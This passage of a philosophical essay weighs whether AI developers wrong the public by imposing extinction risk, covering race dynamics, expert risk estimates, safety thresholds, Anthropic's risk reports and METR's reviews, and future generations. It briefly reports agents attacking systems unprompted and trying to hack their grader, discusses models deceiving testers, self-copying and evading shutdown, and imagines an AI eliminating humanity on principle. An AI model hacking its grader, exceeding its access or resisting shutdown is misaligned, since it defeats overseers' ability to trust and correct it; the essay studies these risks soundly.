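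The companies making this argument cannot all be the safest developer. Several of them could still be safer than whoever would otherwise lead, so the argument is not invalid just because many companies use it. But each company judges its own case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every company believes its own system would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' systems 20%. If all the systems would really carry a 20% risk, and competition between the companies raises the chance that someone builds one from 80% to 95%, the total risk rises from 16% to 19%, even if every founder sincerely believes they are making people safer.

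Häggström suspects this kind of self-deception in Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He praises Amodei for speaking openly about the dangers, but objects that Amodei treats pushing ahead as the only option and sees himself as a hero leading humanity to safety. Häggström thinks glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than money. Although this is speculation about one man's motives, anyone who concludes that the world needs them to build the most powerful technology in history should want a second opinion from people who have nothing to gain.

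Governments can reason the same way. Amodei wants democracies to lead because a country three years behind in powerful AI might be like a medieval army facing Second World War soldiers. A Chinese official who believed this would also have a strong reason to race.

Carlsmith considers whether companies should treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. Some decision theorists hold that a person in this position should act as if choosing for everyone who reasons similarly, which seems to require each company to stop. Carlsmith answers that some developers would keep building whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's choice is not tied to theirs.

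This is a good answer for those developers, but it doesn't excuse companies that would stop if the others did. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If both would prefer to go slower, neither can fairly call the other a reckless rival that leaves it no choice. They owe each other and the public a serious attempt at an agreement to slow down.

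### Lower total risk as a justification

A careful company may infringe people's rights by building risky AI even if its entry cuts everyone's risk of death from 16% to 12%. Suppose it builds first in 60% of cases, with a risk of about 13.3% when it does, and a rival builds first in another 20%, with a risk of 20%. The careful company then exposes everyone to an 8% chance of death from its own AI, while the chance of death from the rival's AI falls from 16% to 4%.

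On McCarthy's theory, the 8% risk is a burden that needs justifying. The people who bear it also benefit from a 12-point reduction in the danger from the rival. This is a stronger justification than any consequentialist defence based on small conveniences to billions of users. But 12 points may not be enough to justify 8 if the good has to exceed the burden by a wide margin.

Making each person safer does not seem enough to show that a company infringes nobody's rights. If Jim shoots a captive, he has killed a man, even though the man would have died anyway and was willing to be chosen. Jim's justification comes partly from the captives' pleas. The public has made no such plea to AI companies, and could still object that a few executives had taken control of everyone's fate. Lower total risk can justify what the company does, but the company still contributes to that risk.

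The fact that someone else would have built the AI justifies much less if building it first does not reduce the risk. A thief who takes a wallet from an unlocked car cannot defend himself by proving that another thief would have taken it. He still took it and must give it back. Similarly, a company that replaces an equally dangerous rival imposes the risk itself and gives people nothing in return.

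Replaceability is not much of an excuse either. An excuse would mean that the company acted wrongly but was not to blame. Fletcher's excuses of ignorance and compulsion seldom help people who chose dangerous work knowing its risks, as many founders of AI companies did. Askell and colleagues attribute some of Anthropic's choices to competition and lack of time, but they accept full responsibility and do not claim an excuse. They also apologise to Claude, in case it can be harmed, for any unnecessary harm the company is doing to it. The people whose lives are at risk seem to have at least as strong a claim to an apology.

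### What a careful developer would owe

A company that relies on the preemption argument has to keep checking whether the argument still holds. If the company finds that it is speeding up the race, or that its systems are no safer than its rivals', it loses its justification and should stop. Carlsmith believes Anthropic may at some point have to leave the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or public safety research. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure. The people who assess the danger should therefore not stand to lose a lot of money if they recommend stopping.

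The company should also slow down whenever it can do so without letting a more reckless developer take the lead. Anthropic has made a similar promise. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. It promises only to seriously consider a pause if a lax competitor is close behind, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

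The most demanding duty is to support a halt that applies to everyone. Suppose such a halt reduced the chance that anyone builds superintelligence to 10%. Even if whoever broke the halt were as reckless as the rival in the table, the total risk would be 10% × 20%, or 2%. To match that without a halt, the careful leader would have to cut the risk from its own and everyone else's systems from 20% to 2.5%.

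A developer whose only justification is that others will build anyway should therefore want every developer stopped, including itself. It would undermine its own defence by lobbying against a workable halt and then citing the lack of one. Carlsmith accepts this duty, and thinks Anthropic should be ready to support and join the right kind of effort to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know far better how to do it safely. When a reader asked why he had not signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, he replied that he was unsure how much public support it should require, and that he might still sign.

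Amodei's proposals are more limited. He wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases. He accepts that stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Someone who thinks superintelligence could be close may find that too slow. Amodei himself estimates that Congress takes several years to legislate, which is a reason to prepare the stricter rules before anyone needs them.

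## How likely catastrophe must be, and whose estimate counts

Hardly anyone would object to an AI system with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, and few would defend launching one with a 50% chance, although Bostrom's simplest model permits anything below 97%. Views differ most between these extremes. For consequentialists, the exact figure matters. In Jones's first model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% makes switching on the AI a mistake. Threshold theories of rights usually set the limit so low that both risks exceed it. People who seem to disagree about ethics may therefore disagree mainly about how risky AI is.

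### Current estimates

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report the newest large expert survey. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. If nobody took new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%. These are not estimates of the chance of extinction, since a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

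Estimates of the chance of extinction, or something close to it, vary much more. People in the industry call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

| Whose estimate | Date | Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
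| AI researchers surveyed by the research project AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power within 100 years | 5% (median), 14.4% (mean) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Extinction within three decades | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Extinction | "not zero" |
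| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | ">10%" |

According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei was answering a question about his p(doom), but his wording could cover disasters that most people would survive. Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that anything more precise than "not zero" would be a guess. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also avoided a number. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expects humanity to rally as the danger grows.

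Some well-known people in technology see almost no risk. The investor Marc Andreessen puts the risk at zero. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates 99.99%, with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has said that an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe people out.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public mistakes these figures for expert measurements. Nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but is not based on data. Some people who give estimates agree. Hinton has called such numbers a wild guess. In a 2011 answer reproduced in *AI Experts on Catastrophe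 Scenarios*, Shane Legg of DeepMind put the risk at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

The figures are imprecise, as these critics say, but an estimate near zero needs support as much as an estimate of 10% does. Among the sceptics, the superforecasters have the best record, having earned that title by accurately predicting political and economic events. Yet in 2022 they gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did reach that standard by then. The tournament's AI experts also underestimated the chance, at about 9%. This is some reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI, though predicting mathematical ability is very different from predicting extinction.

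The motives of those giving estimates also matter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to go on sale. But companies that need permission to build have a reason to play the danger down. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. AI safety researchers may resemble those engineers, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to take up safety research.

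### Facts, evidence and belief

If experts cannot agree on how likely catastrophe is, whether developers infringe a right against risk depends on what kind of risk the right covers. Parfit distinguished between what is wrong given the facts, given the available evidence, and given what the agent believes.

If only the facts count, the experts' disagreement about the odds is irrelevant, because launching a given system infringes either everybody's right or nobody's. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson showed why the facts alone are a poor guide to action. In his example, a doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. Either B or C is the best treatment, but she should clearly give him drug A. Developing AI slowly may be like giving drug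 A, if a fast launch would either bring long lives sooner or kill everyone.

If a developer's own beliefs about the risk determined whether building a system infringes people's rights, a company whose managers all agree with LeCun could build the system that Hubinger fears without infringing anyone's rights, while Hubinger's own employer would infringe everyone's by building it. Companies could then escape their duties by hiring optimists and avoiding tests. People's beliefs affect how much we should blame them, but they are a bad measure of what people owe others.

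On the remaining reading, the estimate that counts is the one a careful person would reach from the evidence that the developer has or could easily get. This reading fits both the doctor and the drunk driver, and it requires developers to look for danger and take disagreement seriously. Suppose a careful person is 90% confident in the experts who see no risk and 10% confident in Hubinger's estimate of 10%. She should then put the overall risk at 1%. To get it below one in 500,000, Smith's illustrative threshold, she would have to give Hubinger's estimate a weight of less than one in 50,000, and it is hard to be that sure about a technology nobody has built.

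Giving weight to every estimate of catastrophe is open to abuse, because anyone can claim that a harmless technology will end the world. An estimate should count only if the people who hold it have relevant knowledge and reasons that others can examine. Many people who worry about AI have both, and so do some sceptics. So if the threshold for the probability of catastrophe is low, disagreement between informed people usually favours caution.

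### Permissible one at a time, forbidden together

Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill innocent people still has to decide what to do when an act only *might* kill one. Jackson and Michael Smith (not the Smith who defends the normalcy view) discuss this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander can save them only by shooting him. The skier probably means to kill them, but he may be innocent.

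If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the prohibition becomes extremely restrictive, so its defenders need a cut-off. Say that the bystander may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. Now suppose two skiers threaten two separate groups, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The bystander may shoot either. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

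1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%,

so she may not shoot both. Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), raises the same kind of difficulty for any theory that gives one moral consideration absolute priority over others.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that anyone who takes individual rights seriously should not add up risks to different people. On their view, each skier can complain only about the 4% chance that he himself is innocent, so the bystander may shoot both. This reply is reasonable for the skiers, but it does not help AI developers, because successive releases endanger the same people. A woman who faces a 2% risk of death in March and another 2% risk in June faces a total risk of nearly 4%.

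In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's potential benefits. He put his own at 2%. Häggström explains that Aaronson considers a risk of this size worth taking because AI might avert the many other dangers humanity faces. A Faust parameter is a personal judgement, so Aaronson's willingness to accept 2% does not waive anyone else's right.

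Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If a 2% risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude and Gemini. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk to 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

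The risks are probably not independent. If all 35 systems shared a flaw that would either kill everyone at the first release or never kill anyone, the total risk would stay at 2%. Surviving early releases would then be very reassuring. It is less reassuring if each new system is more capable than the last and could fail in new ways.

If the total risk is limited, whether one company may release a system depends on what others have already released. AI developers have no such shared limit, but radiation regulators handle a similar problem with two limits. Britain allows a member of the public a yearly dose of one millisievert from all regulated sources, excluding medical treatment. It also plans for no more than 0.3 millisieverts from any single new source, so several nuclear sites cannot each use up the whole allowance.

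### Reactors, aircraft and the first nuclear test

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in guidance first written for nuclear power stations, sets a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. It regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be enough to cause it.

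Hubinger's 10% over a decade averages about 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100 averages about four times the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% averages about half the limit but some fifty times the broadly acceptable level, so a regulator using their figure would still demand every reasonable precaution. These limits are also meant for local hazards, and regulators usually worry more about accidents that kill many people at once.

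Nuclear and aviation engineers calculate these probabilities from tests of components and records of past failures. AI developers have no comparable method, so they could not currently show that a superintelligence met the British standard, even if it did.

The physicists who considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere were in a better position, because they had a theory of the reactions involved. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon calculated that it was very unlikely. In a report dated 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues found that hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. They still called for more work, citing "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

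The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Bethe later denied there had ever been such a chance. If Compton did set that limit, it was more than 6,000 times stricter than Aaronson's.

Good physicists can also be wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that if one risk calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, a calculated risk of one in a billion does not justify that much confidence.

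### Who has to prove what

Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. Reactor operators and aircraft manufacturers already work under this rule. Developers can object that nobody can prove a system will never cause a disaster, so the demand amounts to a ban. The objection is fair if critics would accept no evidence, so critics should say in advance what would satisfy them. But critics need only show that catastrophe is a realistic possibility. The range of informed opinion seems sufficient for that, and developers should then have to answer it.

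Testing alone may not meet the burden. Häggström argues that such testing is close to circular, because testers can trust the results only if the model lacks the ability or inclination to deceive them, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

Anthropic's published risk reports are among the most detailed attempts to argue that catastrophic risk is low. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from AI automating research. In its next report, in August, Anthropic still rated this risk "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in that rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings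 from "very low" to "low".

METR's later criticism was mostly about how fast the danger might grow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the public report that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company called a speed-up above 2 plausible in the private version. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

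In a separate assessment of progress up to October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

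A "low" rating for July's models is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which also covers systems that nobody has built yet. The ratings therefore do little to justify the whole course of development, and they go out of date sooner as progress speeds up. If people's rights depend on the evidence available to the developer, the redactions also prevent the people at risk from judging whether the developer is respecting those rights.

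Outside reviewers have gained better access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive commits the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He also calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

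### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kraus thinks they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overpower humanity, or how the world will change before such an AI exists.

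Researchers can check whether alignment methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those methods to fail once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, whereas Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp break. Before training a new model, developers could publish predictions of how it will behave. A long run of accurate predictions would support the optimists, though it could not rule out a failure once an AI became that strong.

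Some evidence already exists about whether AI could overpower people. Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. If no model comes close to that ability by late 2027, his forecast will look too pessimistic. Researchers would have to test for the ability directly, because good safeguards could also explain the absence of an attack.

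How the world changes before superintelligence depends partly on how much time people have. Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Measurements of how fast AI is accelerating its own development would help show whether that time is available, especially if independent experts could examine the data Anthropic redacted.

More discussion may not resolve the disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to debate the risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%. One of the near-term questions most likely to bring the two groups closer was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire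 resources and avoid being shut down.

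## Whether rights theories can count the loss of future generations

Two people who agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction can still disagree about how bad that risk is. One may count only the 8 billion people who would die, while the other also counts everyone who would have lived later, who could outnumber the dead by a million to one. Rights theories have trouble counting the loss of these later people because every right belongs to somebody. A developer whose AI kills a young woman infringes her right to life. But the daughter she would have had never exists, so the daughter has no right to exist that the developer could have infringed. A simple rights theory therefore counts extinction only as about 8 billion killings.

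Such a theory can still count some people who do not exist yet. A child born in 2030 who died in an AI catastrophe in 2040 would have had the same right to life as anyone else, and developers can foresee today that there will be such children. The theory leaves out only the people who would never exist because of the catastrophe.

### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation may have nearly all of its history still to come. He expected most people to think the difference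 between peace and the first war was greater.

He seems to have been right about most people. Schubert and two colleagues studied how the public judges human extinction (Schubert 2019). Most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More did when told how long and how good the future could be.

A simple rights theory supports the popular answer that going from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is worse than going from that war to extinction. In a world of 8 billion, the first step kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills another 80 million, so the first involves 99 times as many killings.

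Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, reach Parfit's answer by adding up future lives. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected toll of 8,000 lives if only living people count. With Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 possible future people, the expected toll is 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan made a lower estimate of 500 trillion future people if humanity lasted another ten million years, which would put the expected toll at 500 million.

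The longtermist calculation strongly favours caution about AI. Ten years is a millionth of the future Sagan imagined. Someone who accepts his figures should delay AI by ten years if that lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, even if those ten years were worth nothing to anybody.

But adding up future lives can also justify mass killing. If lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, it would be worth killing 7 billion people to achieve it, provided the remaining billion could rebuild. Side constraints forbid this, so a rights theorist has good reason not to account for the loss of future generations by simple addition. Häggström's reservation is that some of Bostrom's estimates, which assume that people colonise space or run minds on computers, are so large that even a risk of 10^−30 would carry trillions of expected deaths, which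 would rule out even crossing a street. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but now considers it an impractical detour. If AI may kill everyone by 2030, he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now.

### Consequentialists with the same gap

Some consequentialist theories also leave out the loss of future generations. Any person-affecting view, including the one in Bostrom's launch models, excludes the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

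Such views also face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who comes to exist depends on who has children with whom and when, which any large change in society alters. Suppose developers race ahead and humanity survives, but by 2150 people live under machines that nobody can control. If the developers had gone slowly, those people would not have existed, because their grandparents would have met other partners or had children at other times. As long as their lives are worth living, the race did not leave them worse off, and a person-affecting consequentialist struggles to say whom it harmed.

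Rights theorists have a better answer, which is that an act can infringe a person's right without leaving her worse off. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman infringes her right even if she is never harmed. Similarly, if the people of 2150 have a right to govern themselves, the developers may have infringed it before those people existed. This answer depends on there being people in 2150 to hold the right, and after an extinction there would be none.

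The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *going* extinct, which is an event, from *being* extinct, the condition that follows. Under a simple rights theory, only the event can be objectionable. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If it used only honest arguments, it would infringe nobody's rights. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

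Torres calls theories that object only to the event of going extinct "equivalence views", and theories that also object to the condition of being extinct "further-loss views". Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still thinks a violent extinction would be bad beyond anything people can imagine. Someone can be appalled by 8 billion killings without caring about unborn generations.

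### Complaints from people who never exist

In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asked what contractualists can find wrong with extinction. She considered four answers: it would prevent many people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would bring pain or early death to people who exist, and it would traumatise them. She accepted only the last two. Contractualists consider only individuals' complaints, so the end of civilisation does not count by itself. The absence of future people does not count either, because if everyone follows a principle that permits them not to create a certain woman, she never exists to be harmed by it.

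Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. They build on Parfit's last paper, in which he argued that existing can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for her. Parfit proposed that an outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. If developers cause extinction, they prevent an outcome in which a great many people would have been glad to be alive. Beard and Kaczmarek think those people's interests in that outcome can ground a complaint.

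If possible people have claims to exist, a couple who use contraception could wrong somebody who might have been glad to exist. Finneron-Burns objects that nearly every action would then be wrong, since even everyday activities affect who exists later. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that claims to exist differ in kind from living people's claims and may have lower priority, in which case the couple would not be acting wrongly.

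It would also leave most of the gap open. Contractualists do not add up complaints across people, so 10^16 complaints from possible people are no stronger than the strongest one among them. If that complaint also ranks below a living person's complaint against being killed, it will hardly change the verdict on a launch that living people object to, though it could matter if no living person objected. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves accept that a contractualist may legitimately deny possible people any claims.

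### The value of humanity, and who counts as human

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick, whose vaccine example supports judging risks by each person's prospects, tries to explain why this difference matters.

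Frick believes that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains that Frick places humanity alongside natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and thinks that responding properly to its value requires being disposed to ensure its survival. On this view, the 99% war damages something precious, while the larger war destroys it. Yet Frick need not conclude that more people are always better, any more than someone who treasures a painting has to want more paintings. His account therefore supports a special objection to extinction without a duty to have as many children as possible.

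Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that Frick can oppose extinction without requiring people to create more humans. People can preserve the Great Sphinx without building another, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if somebody replaces the trees. If the value lies in individual humans, people can respect it without creating more, and may let humanity die out. If it lies in humanity as a whole, people must go on creating humans. Frick has told her that he does not mean to permit extinction. He can probably accept the comparison with a forest, though, since a forester can plant enough trees to keep a forest alive without wanting to plant as many as possible.

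Defining humanity is a harder problem for Frick's view, at least for AI. Frick locates humanity's special value in capacities such as complex language, rational thought, moral sensitivity, art and science, and advanced machines might have all of these. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new moral agents that humans create. Derek Shiller has argued that people should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. If only the capacities matter, the makers of an AI that killed everyone and then produced great art and science could claim that humanity had survived.

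Finneron-Burns blocks this claim by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She borrows from Bernard Williams the thought that it can matter *to us* that humans do these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. Her definition has the odd consequence that humanity would be over if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason. Infected people would surely still have a right not to be killed, so protecting the survival of humanity is different from protecting the rights of humans.

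Frick's argument gives people a reason to prevent extinction, but it gives nobody a right to have extinction prevented, because humanity is not a person to whom developers could owe a duty. Some philosophers think groups can have rights, such as a nation's right to govern itself, and one could try to argue that humanity has a right to survive. But if such a right exists to protect the interests of the group's members, it rests on the interests of people who are already alive.

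### What extinction takes from the living and the dead

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks for the loss of future generations in the lives of people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. The asteroid would not shorten their lives, but Scheffler expects that many of their projects would seem pointless to them, because those projects depend on other people carrying on. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) makes a similar point about medical researchers and political activists, who know that they may die before anyone reaches their goals. Philosophy, literature, sport and religion also get some of their meaning from a history that later generations will continue.

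If Scheffler is right, a rights theory can count part of the loss of future generations, because people who exist would suffer it. The 99% war kills 7.92 billion people whose languages, discoveries and perhaps grandchildren survive them. A war that kills everyone wipes out all of that too, so it is worse for each of those people as well as for the 80 million additional victims. If losing all successors were a tenth as bad as dying, it would add the equivalent of 792 million deaths, about ten times the number of additional killings.

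That still falls well short of Parfit's ranking. For the difference between the two wars to be the larger one, losing all successors would have to be about as bad as dying. Scheffler comes close to saying this when he argues that, in some respects, the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival. But he infers this from how people would react to learning that the world was about to end. In a sudden AI catastrophe, nobody would have time to react, so the loss would count only if events can harm someone by defeating her life's work at or after her death, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

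People also have no general right that others carry on their projects. If nobody reads a novelist's books after her death, she has lost something she cared about, but the public has not wronged her. Scheffler's argument therefore works best as a reason why violating someone's right not to be killed is worse if the killer also destroys her whole society.

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing extinction would wrong the many past people who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. They restate the underlying principle in a later note. If someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, then failing to promote that good wrongs the person who made the sacrifice.

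Unlike Frick's argument, this one would give particular people a claim. It would also apply to a peaceful extinction by universal agreement, because the dead could not have joined in the agreement. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear what must happen for the benefits of a sacrifice to be realised. A soldier who died in 1944 to free France did free it, and several generations have enjoyed the result. It is not obvious that French people must also exist in the year 10,000 for the benefits of his sacrifice to be realised. She also objects that the argument assumes that coming into existence benefits people, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

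A gift does not usually create an unlimited debt. Many people in the past gave their lives for empires or religions that their descendants have reasonably abandoned. The dead may have some claim to respect for what they gave up, but that claim seems too weak to settle by itself whether living people may take a risk. Developers could also say they honour earlier medical researchers by trying to finish their work.

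### Principles that favour an empty world

Some common principles of rights and duties seem to do worse than ignore future generations. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, explains how they can favour there being no more people at all. (Deontology is the family of theories on which acts can be right or wrong for reasons other than their results.)

Many deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Everyone who is born experiences both pain and pleasure. If causing someone's pain counts as harming her, and a harmful act is permissible only when its benefits are far greater than the harm, then having a child is wrong unless the good in the child's life far exceeds the bad, which is a demanding standard for most lives. The philosopher David Benatar, the best-known opponent of procreation, relies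 on the claim that most lives are very bad, but this argument does not.

A second argument is that if nobody may impose serious harm on a person who has not agreed to it, parents seem to wrong their children, who never agreed to illness, grief and death. This should worry critics of AI who rely on the same principle. They can answer that a child who does not exist yet cannot be asked and will usually be glad to be alive, whereas the people AI endangers already exist and could be asked. Parents can also be defended by Parfit's test of rational consent, because most people could rationally agree to a life like their own.

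Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make an even broader argument. Almost any action, even driving to the shops, slightly changes when some couples conceive and therefore who exists later, so it helps cause all the harms those people will suffer and inflict. If doing harm is much worse than allowing it, people should do as little as possible. They do not recommend this, but want deontologists to revise their principles or accept a duty to improve the long-run future.

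D'Alessandro thinks Charlotte Unruh has the correct reply. Unruh holds that when an act does not raise anyone's prior risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A drive to the shops changes who will suffer, but nobody could have said beforehand that it raised any particular person's risk. Building a system that might kill everyone does raise living people's risk, so Unruh's reply excuses the shopper but not the developer.

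A duty not to have children would also not entitle anyone to kill people who might have them, because most deontologists regard constraints as agent-relative. D’Alessandro worries chiefly about AI systems trained to follow such principles. Some philosophers hold that a person should violate a few rights now to keep herself from violating more later. If a machine accepted this view, opposed procreation, and expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, it might eliminate humanity first. It might also persuade people to die out. D’Alessandro notes that a person whose favourite theory approved of extinction would normally take this as evidence against the theory, but that nobody can rely on an AI to do the same.

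He also points to a view on which even the 8 billion deaths are no greater a harm than one. John Taurek argued for this view in 1977 on the grounds that no one person suffers more than their own death. Some who share it would decide whom to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. If they had to choose between human extinction and the death of half of humanity, their lottery would result in extinction one time in three. Few people would accept that, and a believer in rights does not have to. They can hold that each person has a separate right to life and still think it worse to infringe more of these rights.

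### If everyone alive accepted the gamble

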